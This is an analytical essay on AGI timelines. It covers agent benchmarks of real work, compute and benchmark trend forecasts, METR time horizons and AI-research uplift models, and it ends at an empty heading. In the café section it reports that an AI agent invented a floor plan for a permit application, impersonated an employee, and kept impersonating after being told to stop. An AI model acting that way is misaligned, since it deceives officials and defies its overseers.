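The best results come from ORGWorld, a simulation that puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, so an employer's impression of what AI can do would depend heavily on which model they tried.

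### Running a business

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin thinks models fall short because they don't study how to win, as a sensible person would. The best strategy is also rather odd, since it involves talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free and selling only items with very high margins. Some recent models did worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically and the game rewards ruthlessness, so a low score can reflect ethical training as well as limited ability.

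The AI Village lets models work on real projects with modest goals. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. The early models often lost track of their tasks, and people had to intervene. By July 2026, the models mostly stayed on task but spent far too long planning and got little done.

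Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It also made up the floor plan for that application, missed ordering deadlines and bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

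In two months the café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The shop's agent, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

Wiblin calls the café a partial success, since it exists and serves coffee. The losses alone are weak evidence against the AI, because most new cafés run by people also close within a few years. Andon Labs would need to compare the AI with a human manager given the same money and premises to know how much of the loss was due to the AI. The invented floor plan and the second impersonation are stronger evidence, because almost no human manager would do either.

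### Two explanations for the same mistakes

In an earlier experiment, in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and did not do particularly well. Anthropic was optimistic, writing that many of the mistakes were "very likely the result of the model needing additional scaffolding", such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. Better elicitation and tools had brought rapid improvement in other fields, and Anthropic thought it plausible that AI middle managers would arrive soon.

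The difference in developers' effort is a good argument for this view. Anthropic earns a lot of money from its coding agent and has worked hard on it, whereas the AI Village and the vending-machine test are small projects. Some people who use the same models for programming see far fewer of the lapses that spoil the business experiments. But coding agents have also had much more reinforcement learning on their kind of work, so the software around them may not explain the difference. Models are also generally worse at clicking through web pages than at writing code, which would cause extra errors in the AI Village however good its set-up was.

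On the other explanation, the ability isn't there, because managers' decisions don't produce the quick, checkable feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Even months later, a manager may not know whether another choice would have been better. Most of the mistakes fit both explanations:

| Mistake | If the ability is latent | If the ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mona misses ordering deadlines | It needs a calendar with reminders | It can't keep track of many duties over weeks |
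| Mona invents a floor plan | It had no easy way to get measurements | It doesn't notice when it lacks a fact |
| Luna neglects strategy | Nobody told it to review the business regularly | It has had no practice with choices that pay off after months |
| AI Village agents plan for too long | They need deadlines and less awkward tools | They can't tell when more planning is useless |
| GPT-6 Astra misreads its failed runs | A reviewer would prompt it to check | It can't tell a discovery from a faulty experiment |

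Researchers could tell the explanations apart by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only the instructions and support it gets. They could start with Vending-Bench, which costs little to run. If a general instruction to study the market before buying anything took a model from $10,000 to near $60,000, its business sense was latent in the same way as the arithmetic that Kojima brought out with one sentence. In the café, Andon Labs could give the same model a calendar, proper stock records and a weekly review with a critic. The help must leave the decisions to the model, so it could not include a checklist telling Mona to buy fresh tomatoes every Tuesday.

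If good tools and general advice changed little, and only further training on business decisions helped, that would favour the second explanation, but not conclusively, because training can also make an existing but rare skill reliable. To check for such a skill, researchers would have to give the model many attempts at the same decision before the further training. For a café, this requires a simulation, since nobody can rerun the same month 64 times.

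### The agents of late 2025

The best recent example of critics being wrong about a missing ability is in programming. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Others in the industry argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it was a hundred times more reliable or had continual learning. Two months later Karpathy wrote that someone had handed programmers a "powerful alien tool" and that he had never felt so far behind.

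The main change in between was the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers using it in Claude Code found they could leave it to work on a substantial project without expecting it to go wrong in the first five minutes. Some published whole games and apps that it had built from a short prompt over 10 or 20 hours. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He attributes the improvement to more data and computing power, which reduced the chance of a mistake at each step until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself.

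A small improvement in reliability can produce this kind of sudden change. Suppose a job takes a programmer four hours, and delegating it to an agent takes two hours of explaining and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole job. Delegating then takes 2 + 4 × (1 − p) hours on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so it saves time only if p is above 50%. If the job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the agent's reliability from 96% to 97% per step raises its chance of success from 44% to 54%, so delegating starts to save time on average.

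The episode supports plain scaling more than hidden ability. Opus 4.5 was a newly trained model, and in METR's tests it did no better in Claude Code than in a much simpler scaffold. Both explanations could be true if the further training mainly made existing skills more reliable, as it did in the algebra experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Agents became useful without the continual learning that critics said they needed, though the critics may still be right about whole jobs. A programmer who can specify an app and let the agent test it mostly avoids Aschenbrenner's onboarding problem, but an employer who wants an agent to fill a whole job does not. The agents of late 2025 are therefore good evidence that AI developers can make more progress than critics expect without a scientific discovery, and weaker evidence that they can build a drop-in worker without one.

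### From code to cafés

The forecast for messy work depends partly on spillover, meaning how much reinforcement learning on code and maths improves work that a program can't check. With little spillover, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a small business, while with enough of it, more training of the current kind might be sufficient for both. Wiblin considers the amount of spillover one of the four largest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who expect it 15 or more years from now. AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but he has seen no published results.

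The rise in Remote Labor Index scores may partly be spillover from work on coding agents. Models got better at animation, floor plans and jewellery design while their developers were concentrating on coding. Some of the gain may also come from direct practice with graphical programs, since companies don't disclose everything they train on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents computer and browser use as one of that model's main advances.

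Developers can also train models directly on office work. *WorkPilot Performance Lifted by 112,000 AI Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes WorkFactory, a system that generated 112,686 training tasks across 612 occupations. Training on them raised the Elo rating of WorkPilot, a fairly small model, from 879 to 1565 on a version of GDPval. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head results, and on the usual scale a 686-point gap means that the trained model would beat the untrained one about 98% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether the gain carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task. If developers can generate good training tasks for most office work, weak transfer to unfamiliar tasks will delay them less. Weak transfer would still matter for work like Luna's, where a realistic year of business is hard to generate and even harder to grade.

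To test spillover properly, researchers would train one copy of a model on code and maths and another on messy work, using the same amount of computing power for each, and then compare both with the original on messy tasks that neither had seen. Outsiders can run this test on small models, but the result might not hold for the largest ones.

It is also unclear whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing. A twentyfold increase in vending-machine profits can't be compared directly with a ten-point increase on a maths test, because they are measured in different units. Percentage scores can also mislead. GDPval scores are already near their maximum, so if scores on messy tasks keep rising, the gap in points will shrink even if the underlying ability at clean tasks is growing faster.

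A better measure would be the number of months between AI succeeding at a project with a complete brief and succeeding at the same project with missing files, contradictory instructions and a client who changes their mind. No existing test measures this delay, but researchers could write both versions of a project and record it. If the delay shrank from two years to one, that would be strong evidence that the gap was closing.

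Existing results show progress on both kinds of work. AI has probably caught up a good deal on self-contained projects, where the best success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. It is less clear that AI has caught up on work that calls for judgement over weeks, because Fable 5.2, which leads on simulated workdays, still falls short of Epoch's standard for employees. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers that model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds its remaining gaps harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors.

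### Ability and adoption

When AI has less economic effect than its test scores suggest, businesses may be slow to use it, or it may still be unable to do the work. Hong and colleagues favour the second explanation for the tasks they tested. If AI's work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the other 35%, so using AI may save little. Once AI meets all the requirements, the employer can hand over the task, as Epoch partly did with its charts. Economic effects could therefore lag for years behind steadily rising scores and then arrive quickly, task by task.

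Adoption has been fast in some areas. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of about 700% in the first half of 2026, and much of that growth came after agents became useful for programming. Programming is therefore a good place to look for AI's effects on work, because slow adoption can't hide them there.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* These programmers had already adopted AI, and it was plainly able to produce code, but the extra code still had to become a finished product that somebody wanted.

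This result doesn't show how much of the remaining work AI could do. Companies may still have people review every change because they haven't reorganised, in which case releases will catch up as companies reorganise. Or the hard part may be deciding what to build and whether it is good enough, which takes the kind of judgement GPT-6 Astra lacked in Epoch's experiment. A company could find out by giving agents responsibility for some products from first idea to release, and comparing their sales with those of products that people manage. If the agents' products sold as well, slow adoption would be the better explanation for the missing releases. If the agents shipped more software that nobody wanted, the models would still lack something that AGI needs.

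## Forecasts from compute, benchmark and task-length trends

None of the results on messy work gives a date for AGI. To get one, a trend forecaster chooses a measure, a growth rate and a threshold, and each choice can be wrong. A benchmark score may rise because developers have trained for that benchmark, while the underlying ability hardly changes. The growth rate depends on which years the forecaster includes, and two curves that fit the past equally well may soon diverge. The threshold is a judgement, since nobody has measured the score of an undisputed AGI. The date also assumes that whatever has driven the growth will continue to drive it at the same pace.

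### Training compute

The oldest of these forecasts use training compute, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute AGI needs.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her "biological anchors" was the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years (10⁹ seconds), which is about 10²⁴ calculations if the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second. A much higher anchor, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors over the course of evolution. Her other anchors mostly lay between these two and came from estimates of how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's power would need. Cotra weighted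 the anchors, combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median arrival date of about 2050.

The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective compute grew twelvefold every year, using the highest anchor instead of the lowest would push the forecast back by almost 16 years. GPT-4 passed the lowest anchor's raw figure of 10²⁴ in 2023 but did not transform the world.

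Cotra's forecast went most clearly wrong on algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, at a time when only one study had examined the question. Later estimates suggest that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, which means it halves every seven or eight months. Suppose AGI needs a billion times more effective compute than some starting model had, and developers increase physical compute fourfold each year. They would reach AGI in 12 to 13 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but in a little over 8 years at the later rate.

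Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, bases its forecast on a measurement of language models instead of on biology. As developers add compute, a model predicts text better and its writing becomes harder to tell from a person's. If each token gives an ideal judge an average of *d* units of evidence (in natural logarithms) that a machine wrote the text, the judge needs about ln(100) ÷ *d* tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. With *d* at 0.001, that is about 4,600 tokens, the length of a long essay. Halving *d* doubles the length. On this argument, a model that can write text as long as a scientific paper without the judge detecting it should be able to do the work of writing one. Known relationships between compute and prediction error then give the compute required, and the forecasting model's default settings put the median date in the early 2030s.

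The Direct Approach was meant to give an upper limit, since a model might do a job well without imitating a person perfectly. It fits current practice less well than it did in 2023, because much recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which may make a model's text less like a person's.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because none of their dates has passed. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median date to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. The dates this method produces are therefore more than a decade earlier than they were at first, mostly because of better inputs.

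### Many benchmarks on one scale

Test scores measure ability more directly than compute does, but each test is useful only for a while. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. A forecaster can't extend a curve that has reached 100% and can't learn much from one still at zero.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of these short curves into a long one. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

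score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% and one half a unit below scores 27%. The fit can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the fit can compare the old and new models through their results relative to the middling one.

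Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a single scale for model capability and benchmark difficulty. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

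Extending the line for three years takes the score to about 4.4 in October 2028. That number means nothing by itself, so Ho and colleagues converted it to a time horizon. Among models with both measurements, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon, and the fitted formula was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Ho and colleagues forecast 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5, whereas 17 working weeks would be only 680 hours. If so, the forecast is for tasks that take roughly a year of working time. It also depends heavily on the exact score, since an extra 0.1 lengthens the task by almost 50%.

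The ECI's single scale hides some large differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software version it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A model's weakest important ability may matter more for AGI than its average, which can keep rising even if that ability doesn't improve.

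The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks, many of which test mathematics and reasoning while few resemble a job. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. No ECI score corresponds to AGI, since even the two highest-scoring models failed Hong's test of real work.

### Evidence that progress sped up

Fitting one straight line to all these scores assumes a constant rate of progress, which is probably false. Ho and colleagues also fitted two lines, and in the best fit they met in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. However, when they tested their method on artificial data with no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

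Better evidence came in April 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Wiblin puts the increase on the ECI at two to three times since September 2024, but notes that other ways of analysing the data give a smaller increase.

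The pace may have risen again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

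The speed-up shows why the choice of years matters. A forecaster who extended a straight line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because the first reasoning models were about to come out and nothing in the earlier scores indicated this. A trend forecast accounts for new methods only by assuming they will keep arriving at about the old rate.

### How METR times tasks

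METR's time horizon has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish it as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

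Until autumn 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

Each agent gets six runs at every task, and METR checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

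log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8. Both measure how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points would give a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but the horizon at high success rates matters more than the 50%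 horizon to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported the seven-month doubling time. It also found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR sees no sign of the growth levelling off, but the first half of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a plateau might be.

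Later measurements suggest a faster rate. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024.

The same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute. When reinforcement learning used only 1% of the compute budget, a developer could give it 50 times more without buying any new chips. Once it uses half, shifting the rest to it can only double its compute, and after that it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The argument is a good one, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's update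 that month still gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

### From 16 hours to a working year

In mid-2026 the best models had reached about 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR could measure reliably. From there, a forecaster can calculate when AI will have an even chance on much longer software tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings. Starting in July 2026, this gives:

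| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months: about September 2027 | 24 months: about July 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months: about November 2028 | 49 months: about August 2030 |

The choice of rate matters more for longer tasks. The two rates give forecast dates ten months apart for a month-long task and 21 months apart for a year-long one.

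METR has since extended its task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By the new measurements, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). The four-month trend from 16 hours would have reached 40 hours in December. Some of this lead probably comes from the starting point, because 16 hours was the top of METR's scale and the best models may already have been above it. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026 gives tasks of a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in about May 2028.

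Errors in measuring how long tasks take people shift these dates less than might be expected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that METR had timed badly or not at all. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fast rate. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the growth rate wrong too.

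Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. AI systems found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling in task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A good part of the apparent progress from GPT-4 (with a horizon of about 4 minutes) to the models of late 2024 may have come from passing through this range. The growth of 2025 and 2026 was above that range, so the same flaw can't explain the recent speed-up.

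### Software tasks, newcomers and tasks that always fail

The most common criticism of METR's trend is that it relies mostly on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks, which is where AI does best. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon on such tasks does not mean that AI can do a person's eight-hour workday, but replies that other kinds of work seem to follow similar exponential trends at different levels. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found this pattern in areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

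A second criticism is that METR's professionals have never seen the code before, so they work like new hires or freelancers. Wiblin thinks someone who maintains the program every day might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. On such tasks, an AI with a 40-hour horizon by METR's measure would be doing work that takes the company's own expert half a day.

Averages also don't show which tasks a model never completes. By METR's rule of thumb, these are about a third of the tasks near the model's 50% horizon. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. Tasks that always fail today should therefore become possible as horizons grow, but an employer who needs reliable work will have to wait longer than the 50% trend suggests.

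If these corrections are constant factors, a forecaster can convert each one into a delay:

| Correction to the horizon | Divide by | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5's ratio) | 5.5 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Comparison with people who know the code | 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| A kind of work in which AI lags a hundredfold | 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

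With all three corrections, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2031 at the fast rate and late 2035 at the slow one, instead of 2027 or 2028. The corrections probably overlap, and the hundredfold lag is only an example of METR's "several orders of magnitude". Still, someone could fully accept METR's curve and reasonably expect AGI in the 2030s.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) rejects the idea that METR's trend and performance on real research tasks differ by a constant factor. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of real research tasks that their models complete inside the companies. Naam uses the ECI to extrapolate METR's chart and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much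 more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. If that continued, the gap would widen, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct for it.

The gap is real, but a ratio of 133 is probably too high. METR's figure of a working week is the task length at 50% success. Applying GPT-5's ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons would give about seven hours at 80% success, some 36 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's comparison of estimates for the same models gives a ratio of 33.

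Impossible tasks could account for more of it, an objection that Naam discusses. Employees may give a model work that it can't finish however capable it is, because it lacks access to a system or because the idea was bad. If 15% of the tasks are like this, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, even a perfect model has an 80% horizon of zero. The companies could test this by having employees attempt a sample of the failed tasks. Four months is also too short a period to establish a growth rate. For AGI, though, Naam is looking at the right kind of work, and METR's own update has a similar finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, although newer models came closer than those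 of a year earlier.

### Tests that are too easy

A nearly saturated benchmark measures the best models poorly, and those are the models forecasters care about most. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That January, she predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend, and gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

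The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fast rate. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need. By the spring, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

The longer tasks that METR added in November make the test harder, but their lengths are estimates too. Timing four people who each spend a working month on a task would cost about $67,000 at $100 an hour. For a year-long task, it would cost $800,000, and the horizon would have doubled three times at the fast rate before they finished. The further the trend continues, the more it will depend on experts' guesses about how long a project should take. If those guesses are consistently too high, AI will look more capable than it is.

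The ECI needs no data on how long tasks take humans, but it has a similar problem. When no model does well on a new benchmark, all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Both measures are therefore least certain at the frontier, where forecasters have to start extrapolating.

### What task length would be AGI

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to choose the task length that counts as AGI, and no experiment has shown that either a working month or a working year is the right choice. Moving the threshold from a working month to a working year delays the forecast date by 14 months at the fast rate and 25 months at the slow one.

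One argument for a fairly short threshold is that hardly anybody works alone for a year on one indivisible task. Employees split a project into parts, report on their progress and get corrected. METR counts only work that can't easily be split, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. An AI that could reliably handle month-long tasks might complete a year's project one month at a time, with a manager checking its work in between. But somebody has to divide the project sensibly, and if the AI is to replace the manager as well, a one-month threshold may be too short.

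The task length that would indicate AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Software horizons are quite relevant to Aschenbrenner's threshold of an automated AI researcher, but much less relevant to OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the measure. They would treat AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself as a sign that governments should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off. On the current trend, AI could reach that point within months.

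### Compute growth around 2030

All of these dates assume that developers can keep increasing compute, which will get harder towards 2030. The price of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, according to Wiblin. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, their cost will grow about 2.8-fold a year. If a run cost $10 billion in 2028, its successors would cost $78 billion in 2030 and $220 billion in 2031, which very few companies could pay for a single model.

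Chips are also a limit. Total AI compute has been tripling each year, but Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20%. Better chip designs explain some of the difference, and AI's growing share of chip production probably explains more, but that share can't rise above 100%. The market is already tight, and the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026.

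*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower compute growth would delay AI progress by assuming that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a horizon doubling time of seven months becomes 14. The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030 and then holds the growth rate constant. It finds longer delays for longer tasks and higher success rates, because AI reaches those later and more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate.

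As a simple example, suppose horizons double every seven months until January 2030 and every 14 months after that. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on year-long tasks in early 2031, about six months later than in the table above. For an 80% success rate, the date moves from early 2032 to early 2034. On the four-month trend, AI reaches the 50% rate in 2028, before the slowdown begins.

Better algorithms could soften the slowdown. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models, such as Meta's Llama, that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They estimated that better algorithms add about 0.3 capability units a year, more than half of the 0.55 total. This is equivalent to making compute six times as effective every year, but estimates from different families ranged from 1 to 50 times. Researchers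 also need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too, unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate, as it can in the AI Futures Model.

A slowdown would also change how the probability of AGI is spread over time. While compute grows quickly, AI passes another possible threshold for AGI every few months, so the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is fairly high. If growth slowed after 2030, AI would pass these thresholds less often and the chance each year would fall. Someone can therefore think that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and also that, if it doesn't, the wait could be long.

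## Forecasts from how much AI speeds up AI research

AI could partly offset a compute slowdown by taking over more of the research. A newer kind of forecast estimates how much current systems contribute to AI research, then projects when AI could do that research without people. It starts from present ability, as the latent-capability argument does, and extrapolates to a threshold, as trend forecasts do.

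The main difficulty is that "speeding up research" can mean several things. With AI, a company's engineers might write code eight times as fast while its researchers get 2.5 times as much done and its models improve 1.5 times as fast. All three could be true at once, because coding is only one part of research and research is only one source of better models.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a detailed forecast of this kind. Its AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company whose systems improve as effective compute grows. Better systems speed up the search for better algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Since August 2026, the model has also included the need to train a new system before the company benefits from a better algorithm, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely.

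Two of the model's thresholds concern AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without any AI. A company at either threshold might still keep its staff, since people and AI together could do better than AI alone.

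The original model used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters chose a horizon they judged long enough and estimated the effective compute needed to reach it. But nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling of the horizon takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, 20 doublings take 80 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take 35 months. The first three doublings would take 12 months in the first case and 11 in the second, so it is hard to distinguish the two cases using early data.

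### Coding speed and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

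Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends much more on today's uplift than on the required uplift. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 today instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029.

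The doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the figure of 4, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given a date of November 2027.

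The other new method extrapolates growth in AI revenue, which is easier to observe than uplift but also depends on prices and competition. Over five and a half months in early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 8,400%. Wiblin points out that if its fastest recent growth continued, its revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028. A revenue forecast therefore depends heavily on which months it extrapolates from.

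All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring, although the same forecasters chose the inputs. Their overall medians still differed, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070.

### Anthropic's figures about its own research

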